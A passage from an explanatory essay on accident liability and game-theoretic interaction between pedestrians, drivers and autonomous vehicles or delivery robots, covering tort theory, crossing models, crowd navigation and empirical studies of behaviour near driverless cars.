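| Both | 15 | 55 | 85 |

If machine care costs 30, the machine alone should take care. The walker's precaution costs only 10, but it prevents half as much harm, and only 5 more if the machine already takes care. If machine care costs more than 50, for example 60, the walker alone should take care.

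Calabresi treated justice as "a veto or constraint on what can be done to achieve cost reduction", so a solution could reduce costs and still be unacceptable.

### Costs missing from the totals

Two liability rules can lead the same person to take care, at the same total cost, but divide that cost differently. Suppose that machine care costs 60, so the walker should be the one to take care. Under negligence, the deployer has done nothing wrong by leaving the machine as it is, so the walker spends 10 on care and also bears the remaining harm of 60, for a total of 70. Under strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, the walker still spends 10, since a careless walker would lose the right to compensation, but the deployer pays the 60.

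They also don't show who gains. The deployer earns money from the delivery and the customer gets lunch, while the walker may get nothing. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, argues that accident law should give this more attention and share the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly. The gains also affect whether the machine should be on the path. If its trip is worth 50 to the deployer and the customer together, it isn't worth a total cost of 70. Under negligence, the deployer would send the machine anyway, because it pays for none of the harm. Under strict liability, it would have to pay 60 and wouldn't send the machine.

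The number of walkers also matters if the 60 buys a better sensor, because the sensor protects everyone the machine passes. With two walkers, care by both costs 20 and leaves harm of 120, a total of 140, while the sensor still costs 60 and leaves harm of 40, a total of 100. One extra walker is enough to make the machine the cheapest cost avoider again, and each further walker adds 50 to the difference. The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent that contacts thousands of strangers. It does not apply to care that the machine has to repeat for each person, such as slowing down, because that cost grows with the number of people.

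Costs can also change over time. Engineers may bring the cost of machine care down from 60 to 30, but they can't do much about a walker's eyesight or reactions. For someone who is blind or uses a walking frame, the cost of care may already be far above 10. If a court looks only at present costs and leaves precautions to the walker, the deployer has little reason to pay for research that could make machine care cheaper. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested in 1972 that courts should instead ask who is in the best position to compare accident costs with avoidance costs and act on the result. With a fleet of machines, that will usually be the deployer, which can collect records of near misses and change the design. But research can fail, and if machine care never gets cheaper and only one walker is at risk, making the machine take care wastes 10.

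### Shavell: how much to drive and how much to walk

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, the economist Steven Shavell (1980) analyzed mathematically how people choose both how carefully to act and how much to do. He called the amount a person drives or walks their activity level. Careful drivers still hit someone occasionally, and they do so more often the more they drive. Under negligence, they don't pay for those accidents, so they have no reason to consider them when deciding how much to drive, and may go for a drive on a whim. Under strict liability they do pay, so they drive only when the trip is worth its risk to others. Taxi companies would include the expected cost of injuries in their fares, and people would take fewer taxis.

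If the amount people walk also affects accident risk, strict liability leads them to walk too much in the model. Walkers who take care and know that drivers will compensate them have no financial reason to walk less. Under negligence, they bear the losses themselves, so they walk the right amount given how people drive.

Shavell proved that no rule based on the victim's losses and the two parties' care can get both activity levels right. Suppose a driver and a walker are both careful, and the total expected loss is the amount of driving times the amount of walking times *l*. Suppose also that the driver has to pay the walker *q* for each *l* of expected loss. The driver will drive the right amount only if *q* equals *l*, so that the driver bears the whole loss. The walker will walk the right amount only if *q* is zero, so that the walker bears it. No rule can do both, because compensation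 moves the loss from one person to the other.

Shavell noted that combining a negligence rule with a tax on how much people drive would be efficient, since drivers would pay the state for the expected losses while walkers still bore the actual ones. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a 2026 article in the *Southern California Law Review*, considers a tax on vehicle miles and a congestion charge for robotaxis to address pollution, road wear and traffic. Such a tax could also cover injury risk, and the article argues that a few fleet companies are easier to regulate than millions of drivers. The drawback is that an injured walker would get nothing from the tax.

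Shavell concluded that without a tax, the choice is "between the lesser of two evils". Strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence is better if reducing driving matters more than reducing walking. He thought this helped to explain why courts already apply strict liability to activities such as keeping wild animals. The keeper is doing something distinctive and dangerous, while the victim's activity is usually "part of what it is to carry on a normal life" and so not something the law should discourage. The same contrast applies quite well to a pavement robot and a pedestrian.

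Courts could in theory fix the problem by including activity levels in due care, but they would then have to decide how many miles a person should drive. Shavell similarly argued that a firm under the negligence rule can be expected to do too little safety research if courts don't count research as part of due care. This is a reason to prefer strict liability for machines that engineers are still improving.

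American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that they should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. Under that requirement, a robot company could escape strict liability just by putting so many robots on the street that they become common.

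The 1980 model leaves out the costs of running the courts, people's dislike of risk, and fairness. Shavell acknowledged this, and also that his analysis did not explain why negligence remained the main rule in Britain, America and Western Europe. One possible reason is that strict liability may produce more claims, and disputes are expensive.

### Fletcher: unequal risks

The legal scholar George Fletcher thought this way of reasoning neglected the rights of the injured person. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), he argued that people must accept the ordinary risks they impose on each other, but that a person injured by a risk greater than, and different from, any they impose in return has a right to compensation. He called such a risk nonreciprocal. Two aeroplanes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither pilot owes the other compensation unless someone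 was negligent. The houses below don't endanger the planes, so a plane's owner should pay for damage on the ground even if the pilot flew carefully. Fletcher put driving in the same class, because drivers as a group impose a nonreciprocal risk on pedestrians.

This rests on the principle that everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security. Fletcher (1986) later described his theory as Kantian and the cost-benefit approach as utilitarian.

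Fletcher's argument is most persuasive when the machine is useful. In the nineteenth century, American judges increasingly excused risks whose benefits exceeded their costs. A streetcar company that knew its cars sometimes jumped the tracks could argue that better rails would make fares much higher. Fletcher asked why streetcar passengers should prosper at the expense of innocent victims. The cost-benefit comparison shows that the streetcars are worth having, but not that the people they hit should bear the loss. If the benefits are larger than the harm, the people who enjoy them can afford to pay compensation. To keep useful activities going, Fletcher thought the public should subsidise any that compensation would ruin, or compensate the victims itself.

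In the invented case with machine care at 60, the deployer would have to compensate the walker for the remaining harm under Fletcher's theory, even though the walker is the cheapest cost avoider. Fletcher allowed excuses, for instance if the person who created the risk could not have known about it. Deployers could seldom use that excuse for ordinary collisions, because anyone can foresee them.

Economists have several replies. Coase argues that even a nonreciprocal risk requires two people, and that compensating one of them may lead that person to do too little to avoid harm. Shavell argues that economics already explains Fletcher's cases, though he thinks Fletcher would probably not welcome this interpretation. In most of those cases, he says, controlling the injurer's activity matters more than controlling the victim's.

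Careless victims are also a problem for Fletcher's theory. He said that a victim who imposes an excessive risk on the defendant makes the risks reciprocal again, and so loses the right to compensation. But someone who walks into the road without looking mainly endangers themselves, and Fletcher conceded in a footnote that his theory does not explain why such people should recover nothing. He was also unsure how to compare a car with a bicycle, or how to treat a motorist who runs down a pedestrian on the way to his own parked car. A pedestrian who often orders lunch by robot presents a similar problem.

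Shavell's reply explains what courts do better than it answers Fletcher. If a mileage tax gave deployers the right incentives, an economist who cared only about total cost would not mind that the injured walker got nothing, but Fletcher would. They agree on strict liability in many cases, but Shavell supports it because having to pay influences the deployer, while Fletcher supports it because the deployer owes compensation to the person who was hurt.

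### Three railway cases

American judges had to decide who should take precautions long before these theories existed. The facts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *LeRoy Fibre Co. v. Chicago, M. & St.P. Ry* (1914) are close to Coase's example. A factory at Grand Meadow, Minnesota, stored about 230 stacks of flax straw in two rows on its own land, beside a railway that was there first. The nearer row was 70 or 75 feet from the centre of the track. In April 1907, in a high wind, a fire started in the second row just after an engine had passed, and every stack burned. The jury found that the engineer had been careless with sparks, but it decided for the railway because the factory had been negligent in stacking flax so close to the track.

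The Supreme Court held that the jury should not have considered the factory's carelessness, because lawful use of one's own land "cannot be subjected to the servitude of the wrongful use by another". The factory had to guard against sparks from a carefully run railway but not a careless one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote separately that distance mattered. If someone stacked flax so close to the track that even a well-run train would probably set it alight, he did not think the owner should recover merely because this train was badly run.

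On Calabresi's test, Holmes may have had the better argument, since moving the stacks back could have been cheap. However, the majority's rule stops a railway from taking over part of its neighbour's land through its own carelessness. If landowners had to allow for badly run engines, they would have to keep a strip of ground along the track empty, and the careless railway would pay nothing for it.

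Holmes also wrote the Court's opinion in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927). Nathan Goodman drove his truck onto a level crossing where a building hid the line until he was almost on it, and a train going at least 60 miles an hour killed him. His widow won at trial, but the Supreme Court reversed the verdict. Holmes wrote that a driver knows "he must stop for the train, not the train stop for him", and that a driver who can't otherwise be sure the line is clear must stop and get out to look.

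A train can't stop quickly, so at the last moment the motorist is the cheapest cost avoider. But the railway had already chosen how fast to run trains over a blind crossing and whether to install gates. Under Holmes's rule, those choices hardly affected liability if the motorist had stayed in the vehicle.

Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), Justice Benjamin Cardozo limited the rule. John Pokora had stopped his truck at a crossing in Springfield, Illinois, where standing boxcars blocked his view. He listened, heard no bell or whistle, drove on, and was hit by a passenger train on the main track. Cardozo wrote that getting out to look is unusual, probably futile and sometimes dangerous, because another train may arrive while the driver is walking back and starting the truck. He left it to a jury to decide whether Pokora had been careful enough. In the terms of the table,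 Holmes had required a precaution that burdened drivers and often did not reduce the harm.

### Presumed driver liability in the Netherlands

A legislature can also decide in advance that the machine's owner or keeper will usually pay. Article 185 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act requires the owner or keeper of a motor vehicle that hits a pedestrian or cyclist to compensate the victim, unless the crash was due to circumstances beyond the driver's control, which is very hard to prove. Dutch courts have added that even when victims are at fault, children under 14 recover all their losses and older victims recover at least half, unless they acted intentionally or with recklessness close to intent.

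This is close to what Fletcher wanted, but it keeps some of the financial incentive that economists worry about losing. In the invented case, a careless adult pedestrian might have to bear half of a harm of 100, so spending 10 on care would still be well worth it. Young children have no such incentive, but the prospect of reduced compensation would hardly change how a six-year-old crosses the road.

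The liability rule may have helped make Dutch streets safe, but the country's low casualty figures can't show how much it contributed, because the Netherlands also built separate cycle paths and slowed traffic in residential streets. The rule governs compensation and does not make a driver guilty of an offence. The driver's insurer usually pays, which spreads the cost among motorists through their premiums.

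## Models of people and cautious machines in each other's way

Liability rules influence behaviour by making somebody pay after a crash. A car's software can influence it too, because pedestrians who know a car will always stop for them have less reason to wait. Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, used game theory to work out what might happen to cities if most cars were this cautious. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) summarises his journal article on the subject, "Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities".

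### Millard-Ball's game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash. Millard-Ball sees a similar game at a crosswalk, where a pedestrian and a driver can each go or yield. In the invented payoffs below, going first is worth 1, yielding is worth 0, and a collision is worth -10,000 to the pedestrian and -1,000 to the driver. Each cell lists the pedestrian's payoff first.

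| | Driver yields | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Pedestrian goes | 1, 0 | −10,000, −1,000 |

Two of these outcomes are stable, meaning neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. Either the pedestrian goes and the driver yields, or the driver goes and the pedestrian waits. The payoffs don't determine which one happens, so local custom matters. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* explains that stepping out is riskier where pedestrians normally wait, which gives them even more reason to wait. Millard-Ball writes that on most streets pedestrians yield even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted.

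If a car always yields, the right-hand column of the table no longer applies, and the pedestrian gets 1 by going and 0 by waiting. Millard-Ball says that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than swerve, which autonomous cars can't do.

### When it pays to cross

Few cars are perfectly safe, so a pedestrian still has to weigh the benefit of crossing quickly against the chance of injury or death. Millard-Ball phrases the question as "what are the odds of survival?" in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*.

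Let *B* be the gain from not waiting, *H* the harm from a collision and *p* the chance that the car hits the pedestrian. Waiting gains nothing. Crossing gains *B* and costs *p* × *H* on average, so it pays to cross when

*p* × *H* < *B*.

If *B* is 1 and *H* is 10,000, the pedestrian should cross only if *p* is below 1 in 10,000. The pedestrian therefore waits when the risk is 1 in 1,000, an expected loss of 10, and crosses when it is 1 in 100,000, an expected loss of 0.1.

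The safer car may hit more people. If a million pedestrians follow the rule, the first car hits nobody because none of them crosses in front of it, while the second hits about ten because they all do. The pedestrians as a group are still better off by their own reckoning, since they gain 1,000,000 and lose 100,000. But anyone who looked only at the collision count would conclude that the second car was more dangerous.

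The rule also depends on knowing which cars are cautious. Yvkoff (2016) reports in *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* that Millard-Ball recognised this, and that Volvo planned to leave the autonomous cars in its pilot programme unmarked. Suppose nine in ten cars have the lower risk, one in ten has the higher, and nobody can tell them apart. The average risk is then about 1.09 in 10,000, just above the threshold, so pedestrians should still wait. A few human drivers could therefore keep pedestrians off the road, which would benefit all the other cars.

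Real pedestrians don't follow the simple rule exactly. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people who have waited a long time accept shorter gaps in traffic. The rule can account for this if *B* grows as people become impatient. Some studies find that people are more willing to cross in front of a faster car than a slower one when both would take equally long to arrive. This is harder to explain, because the faster car would do more harm, so *H* is higher. People may be mistaking distance for safety, since the faster car is farther away at that moment.

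Wang and colleagues built a simulated pedestrian that learns a more detailed version of the same trade-off. It earns 40 points for reaching the other side, loses 120 if a car hits it, and loses 0.2 every second. It also receives smaller penalties for near misses, running and stepping back. The simulated pedestrian learned to hesitate more in dense traffic and to retreat from danger, as people do. But the collision penalty equals the penalty for only ten minutes of delay, so the points are better understood as settings that produce realistic behaviour than as estimates of what people value.

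The simulated cars were set not to yield to pedestrians during training, so that the simulated pedestrian could not rely on them yielding. In a later test where the cars yielded more, the pedestrian crossed more directly and took less evasive action. Millard-Ball would predict this, but the traffic in that test was also slower and lighter.

Because *B*, *H* and people's beliefs about *p* are hard to measure, the rule can be adjusted to fit almost any behaviour. A fair test would change only people's belief about how likely the car is to stop. If people were no more likely to cross when they trusted the car to stop, the rule would be wrong, or at least much less important than habit and courtesy, which it leaves out. Researchers have run such tests with real and simulated driverless cars.

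### How far caution can protect people

Millard-Ball says that pedestrians can cross with impunity only if speeds and sight lines leave the car enough room to brake. A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second, so it covers 6.9 metres during a half-second delay before braking. If it then brakes at 7 m/s², it needs another *v*²/2*a*, or 13.8 metres, for a total stopping distance of about 21 metres.

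If someone steps out 10 metres ahead, the car has about 3 metres left to brake and hits them at roughly 44 km/h. No programming can prevent the collision once the person is in the road, unless there is room to swerve. The car could have slowed earlier, but if it did so for everyone on the pavement who might step out, it would rarely reach 50 km/h in a busy street.

At 30 km/h the same car stops in about 9 metres. Pedestrians can therefore rely on cautious cars much more at low speeds than at high ones, so Millard-Ball's prediction should come true first in slow streets. If people in slow streets full of recognisably driverless cars still waited as they do for human drivers, that would be evidence against the prediction.

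### Three possible futures for cities

Millard-Ball considered three outcomes, according to Scientific American. In "pedestrian supremacy", people cross wherever they like, and cars become so slow in city centres that they drop passengers at the edge. More people walk, and dense neighbourhoods become more attractive. In the "regulatory response", cities put up fences, fine pedestrians who step into the road, and hold them liable for most collisions. In the "human driver" outcome, people keep driving themselves because driverless cars are too slow. Millard-Ball wrote that riding in one would be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

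The regulatory response would repeat much of what Los Angeles did in the 1920s, but for a different reason. Motordom wanted pedestrians out of the way of cars that might kill them. The new rules would stop pedestrians from delaying cars that would almost never hit them, so the safety argument for jaywalking laws would be much weaker. The human driver outcome is also awkward, because a driver's advantage over a driverless car comes from being more likely to hit someone.

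The game shows why each of these outcomes is possible, but not which is most likely. That depends on how much delay passengers will tolerate and how cities respond to it. Millard-Ball said planners could choose either fences or more pedestrian streets.

### The freezing robot problem

A cautious robot can get stuck even if nobody tries to take advantage of it. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the "freezing robot" problem. The robot predicts where each person will go and looks for a route that avoids them all. In a dense enough crowd, its planning software classifies every route as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. There is usually a way through because people make room for one another, but the software doesn't account for this.

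In his doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), Peter Trautman argued that even perfect predictions would not solve the problem. The planner scores each route by its length and penalties for collisions, averaged over the paths that people might take. If the predictions are exact, there is nothing to average, and the planner searches for a route between the known paths. But each extra person takes up more of the same limited floor, so the best remaining route scores worse and worse. Uncertainty adds to the problem by spreading each person's possible positions over a larger area.

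For example, a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder towards the robot leaves no gap. They would probably move apart to let it through, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed sends the robot all the way round them.

Trautman considered two ways to fix this. The planner could assume that everyone will give way to whatever route the robot takes, but he thought that this would create an "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous robot. He preferred to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict everyone's paths together. His model starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

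1 − α exp(−*d*²/2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the width of the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when they are in the same place, about 0.4 at distance *h* and almost 1 at three times that distance. Combinations in which anyone collides therefore become very unlikely. In the most likely combination, everyone bends their path a little, and the robot follows the path it has in that combination.

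Trautman tested the model at lunchtime in a Caltech dining hall, where a robot had to travel six metres through the crowd. He followed the robot, stopped it whenever a collision seemed imminent, and counted those runs as unsafe. A planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63 per cent of 126 runs, often because it crept along the walls to avoid people. The full cooperative planner was unsafe in 19 per cent of 108 runs, and a simpler cooperative planner, with cruder predictions of where people were heading, was unsafe in 28 per cent of 89. Modelling cooperation therefore seems to have mattered more than detailed prediction.

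Trautman himself decided when to stop the robot and knew the purpose of the experiment, so the exact percentages may not be very reliable, but the difference is still large. The cooperative planner was no longer safe above about 0.8 people per square metre. People steering the robot by remote control never needed an emergency stop.

The improvement depended on diners making room. Trautman's main measures were unsafe runs and the robot's travel time, neither of which includes the time diners lost. His model allows for people who won't make room. If they keep going as the robot gets closer, the prediction changes and the robot goes round them. But that takes time, and someone who hasn't seen the robot or can't move quickly may at first look just like someone about to step aside. The model would fail where people often didn't make room, or did so too late.

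Researchers are still working on the problem. *Frozone* (2020) describes a robot that tracks pedestrians and identifies those likely to make it freeze. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) proposes another remedy for mixed crowds that the robot can only partly observe.

### A vehicle that sometimes refuses to yield

Another possible solution is for the machine to yield usually but not always. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested a model called Sequential Chicken, in which a pedestrian and a vehicle repeatedly choose between going fast and going slow as they approach each other. The model measures everything in seconds, including how bad a crash would be. Each side becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but always keeps some chance of not yielding, so that the other can't safely ignore it.

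With the invented payoffs for chicken, the vehicle would need to keep going in only about one in 10,000 encounters to remove the pedestrian's advantage. At that rate, if a million people stepped out anyway, it would hit about 100 of them. Soni and Fox suggest that coming uncomfortably close might be enough of a threat. Since discomfort is much less bad than injury, the vehicle would have to cause it much more often.

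Twenty-seven volunteers were each asked to cross in front of a real automated vehicle 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to take small steps from tile to tile. A passenger could stop the vehicle at any time. When the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first in 57 per cent of cases. The volunteers became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts.

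However, the crash cost that best fitted their behaviour was only three seconds, and people would give up more than that to avoid being run over. Soni and Fox think the volunteers may have been avoiding an invasion of their personal space as well as a collision. The volunteers may also have felt safe. The passenger made three emergency stops, and each time the volunteer admitted to deliberately testing the passenger and said they would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. The experiment therefore supports the predicted pattern of yielding but is weak evidence of how people would value the risk from a vehicle at normal speed. A better test would be whether the same model still fitted at higher speeds, with a believable crash cost.

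### Planning to influence human drivers

A car can also change what people do without threatening them. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) noted that autonomous cars usually predict where other drivers will go and keep out of their way, which makes the cars defensive and hard to read. Their planner instead predicts how a driver will respond to each action the car might take, and chooses the one whose predicted response best serves the car's objective.

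In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh explains the method as a leader–follower game. The car moves first, and the model assumes the driver then acts roughly in their own interest. To work out what drivers want, the researchers chose features such as distance from other cars and from the edge of the lane, then used driving-simulator data to estimate how much weight drivers give each one.

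The planner produced some tactics that nobody had programmed in. The car merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that they would go first. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended the method so that the car could test a driver, for example by edging forward, to learn whether they were attentive or how they drove. User studies supported the approach in both papers.

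The same planner can help the other driver by backing up or make them adapt to the car by blocking two lanes, depending on what its designers tell it to optimise. If the objective includes only the car's own progress and safety, the other driver's lost time doesn't count. Designers could add that lost time to the objective, but a deployer whose customers want to arrive quickly has little reason to give it much weight.

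The method also assumes that people keep responding as they did in the training data. Drivers who learn that an autonomous car will always yield might refuse to let it merge. The human would then be the leader and the car the follower, as in Millard-Ball's game. Experiments in which the same drivers meet the car many times could show whether its influence lasts. If it faded, the model would need to include how drivers learn.

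### Measuring who makes room

Counting collisions and delays doesn't show whether the robot or the person did the avoiding. Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, proposed a way to measure this. At each moment, they calculate how close two walkers would come if both kept their current speed and direction. When one of them changes course or speed, that walker gets credit for however much the change reduces the conflict.

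In their simulations, a person meeting an unresponsive robot head-on did all of the avoiding. When both followed the same avoidance rules, each did half. When they crossed at right angles under those same rules, the robot did 44 per cent and the person 56, because the person also slowed down.

An equal split is not always fair. Probst and colleagues say that if a robot comes up behind someone, it is fine for the robot to do all the avoiding, since the person can't be expected to see it, but unacceptable for the person to have to jump aside. The measure also misses some of the ways people accommodate robots. It assumes that people would otherwise have carried on as they were, and in these simulations it covered only the last 12 seconds before the person and the robot were closest. It would not count someone who took another corridor to avoid the robot.

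Robots can do more of the avoiding if they start early. *Look Further* (2026) describes a robot for residential buildings that begins to make room from eight metres away. It also cites an earlier study in which people rated stopping as a robot's most polite and most trusted behaviour, and passing quickly as the worst. Someone in a corridor may therefore be happy with a robot that freezes, unless it is blocking the way or they are waiting for it to deliver something.

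Most research on how robots should move among people takes place in simulations and laboratories, according to *Walking with Robots* (2026). Simulated people usually follow the avoidance rules researchers give them, so a simulation can't show whether real people will make room or how much they mind doing it.

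## Experiments and surveys on behaviour near driverless cars

Millard-Ball predicted that pedestrians would step out in front of cars that always yield. Researchers have since tested this with virtual reality, questionnaires, staged encounters with real cars and recordings of traffic. Some people crossed more boldly in front of automated cars and others more cautiously. Much of the difference seems to come from how sure people were that the car would stop.

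### A pizza-delivery game

Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, had 36 people play a virtual-reality game at the University of Oldenburg. Players wore a headset and walked across a room to deliver pizza to a customer on the far side of a busy street. Cars came in two waves about three seconds apart, and a player could cross between the waves or wait until every car had passed. A delivery earned one point, or two if it beat a timer. The players believed that if they were run over, the game would end and they would lose their bonus.

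The car at the front of the second wave was sometimes automated and sometimes human-driven. The automated car always stopped for anyone who stepped out, while the human driver stopped only if the player gestured, and then only half the time. Players crossed in front of the automated car about 73 per cent of the time and in front of the human-driven car about 26 per cent. But when Şahin and colleagues compared trials in which the human driver would also stop, the figures were 71 and 72 per cent. Players therefore seem to have cared about the risk of being hit, not about whether a computer was driving. They also crossed more often when waiting would lose them the extra point (49 per cent against 35), which fits the crossing rule because they had more to gain by not waiting.

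The 73 per cent figure is not a forecast for real streets, because the players were 25 on average, rated the game as not very realistic and risked a few euros at most. The researchers had also told them in advance that automated cars always yield, so that they would act like people who had lived with such cars for years. An earlier virtual-reality study of 180 people found that pedestrians waited longer when the traffic included automated cars. Şahin and colleagues, who cite that study, think their briefing may explain the difference.

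### Hesitation in front of automated cars

*Young and older adult pedestrians' behavior when crossing a street* (Dommes, Merlhiot and colleagues, 2021) reports a French virtual-reality experiment in which 30 adults aged 21 to 39 and 30 aged 68 to 81 walked across a simulated two-way street. The automated cars were easy to recognise and always stopped, while the ordinary cars never braked. When automated cars came in both lanes, people set off later and took longer to cross. The younger adults hesitated most, especially when a car was close and braked suddenly.

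When an automated car gave way in the near lane and ordinary cars were approaching in the far lane, people crossed in shorter gaps and had more collisions than in any other condition. The older participants took these risks much more often than the young ones.

Crossing in front of the automated car hardly counts as taking advantage of it, since the car had signalled that pedestrians could cross. The collisions happened because some cars yielded and others didn't. A car that stops may make the whole street feel safe, and an 80-year-old then has to judge the traffic in the far lane while standing in front of the stopped car. Because the automated cars always yielded and the ordinary ones never did, the experiment can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of yielding.

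Field experiments put people near real cars, which usually only appear to be driverless. In *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016), a driver hid inside a car-seat costume so that the car seemed empty. Sixty-seven people met it at a crosswalk and a traffic circle, and most managed to decide whether to cross without an explicit signal. *I, AV* (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023), a British study, used the same method and found that some pedestrians meeting the car for the first time still gestured at it, apparently to thank it or to show that they meant to cross.

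A Dutch field experiment, *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, led 24 people to believe they were facing a self-driving car. Participants indicated their critical gap, the gap below which they would no longer start to cross. One of the researchers, Sander van der Kint, told Delta, the news site of Delft University of Technology, that neither the gaps nor the participants' reported stress differed significantly between vehicle types. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and for safety reasons none of them crossed the road.

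In Spain, Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 32 people crossing in front of a car that really was driving itself, with a backup driver hidden behind the sun visor. The car approached a university crosswalk at 30 km/h and began braking either 40 or 20 metres before it. People stepped into the car's lane sooner when it braked early. A green light on the bumper also made them cross sooner, but only when the car also braked early. Even the late braking was mild, at about 1.7 m/s², a quarter of the 7 m/s² in the emergency stop calculated earlier.

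After the trials, 24 of the 32 participants felt more confident about crossing in front of an automated car, and one felt less confident. Each had crossed in front of the car only a few times, so the hesitation that Dommes and colleagues found might fade quickly. However, many participants were university staff or the researchers' friends and relatives. There was also no human-driven car for comparison, so participants might have grown just as confident about any car that kept stopping for them.

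### What people say they would do

*Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles* (2022) is an Australian questionnaire study of 493 people. In some risky scenarios, respondents were more willing to cross in front of a fully automated car than a human-driven one. People who trusted the automated cars more were also more willing to cross. The hesitation in the French experiment may not contradict these results, because both studies found bolder crossing in some situations and not in others. The Australian respondents also had time to think, and no car was coming towards them.

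Ye, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Wait or cross?*, showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of automated trucks driving in convoy and asked when they would cross. On average, people let about five gaps pass and chose a gap of 5.35 seconds. Perceived risk affected their choices more than trust or general habits did, and people who trusted automated trucks tended to see less risk. The study didn't include human-driven trucks for comparison, so it doesn't show whether automation made people bolder.

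In *Pedestrians' Perceptions of and Behavioral Responses to Driverless Cars*, Guerra, Dong and Daziano (2023) surveyed 1,003 residents of the Philadelphia and Seattle areas. They randomly assigned each respondent to imagine a city where none, half or all of the cars were driverless. They described driverless cars as stopping automatically for pedestrians and looking like other cars. Each respondent then chose 12 times between crossing mid-block and walking to the nearest signal, on streets that varied in width, speed, traffic and light.

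Researchers concluded from a survey that people might worry less about jaywalking in light traffic once driverless cars are common. The evidence for this is thin. The odds that a respondent would jaywalk were 2.2 times as high in light traffic as in heavy traffic when all cars were driverless, and 2.0 times as high when none were.

The published coefficients can also be used to compare a pedestrian's chance of jaywalking with different shares of driverless cars. Suppose a 40-year-old woman who seldom jaywalks is two and a half minutes' walk from a signal, on a one-way, single-lane street with light traffic at 25 miles per hour and good visibility. Her estimated chance of crossing where she stands is about 60 per cent if no cars are driverless, 52 per cent if half are and 64 per cent if all are. On a two-way road with three lanes each way, heavy traffic at 35 miles per hour and poor light,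 it is 6 per cent with no driverless cars and 4 per cent with only driverless ones. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

People who already jaywalked more than eight times a week may be an exception. When no cars were driverless, their odds of jaywalking were about five times those of people who seldom jaywalked, and when all cars were driverless, about ten times. The change from five to ten times is also uncertain, but it suggests that any increase in jaywalking might come mostly from people who already do it often.

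Roughly half of the respondents felt less safe as pedestrians with driverless cars on the road, and only about 14 per cent felt safer. Among those who followed the technology closely, about a third felt safer. Familiarity may have made them more confident, but people who like driverless cars could also be more likely to follow the technology.

### Drivers who cut in front of Waymo cars

Drivers can take advantage of a cautious car too, by cutting in and leaving it to brake. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic recordings made by the robotaxi company's cars. Their program searched 25,906 clips of about nine seconds each for cars moving into the lane just ahead of another vehicle, and found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front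 of other vehicles nearby.

When vehicles cut into the lane, the median gap as they entered was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of other vehicles. The difference remained when the researchers compared cars at similar speeds. The effect is small by the usual standards (Cohen's *d* is 0.22). If someone picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the one in front of the Waymo would have the shorter gap about 57 per cent of the time.

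Gaps under five metres were rarer in front of Waymo cars, at 9.1 per cent against 14.4, although drivers who were simply exploiting the Waymo might have been expected to make more of these very close cut-ins. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's reliable braking stops gaps from staying that short. To explain the overall pattern, they consider that some drivers may exploit the Waymo deliberately and that others may have come to feel, without thinking about it, that a smaller gap is safe. The recordings can't show what a driver intended. The Waymo also leaves more space ahead, which could have affected where people cut in.

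The speed figures are inconclusive too. Cars cutting in front of a Waymo were typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 km/h for cars cutting in front of other vehicles. The paper presents this as evidence that drivers exploit Waymos. But a faster car that has just moved in front is pulling away, which makes a short gap less dangerous. The paper also states that the Waymo was at least as fast as the other car in 91.4 per cent of cases, which can't be true if the typical car cutting in was faster.

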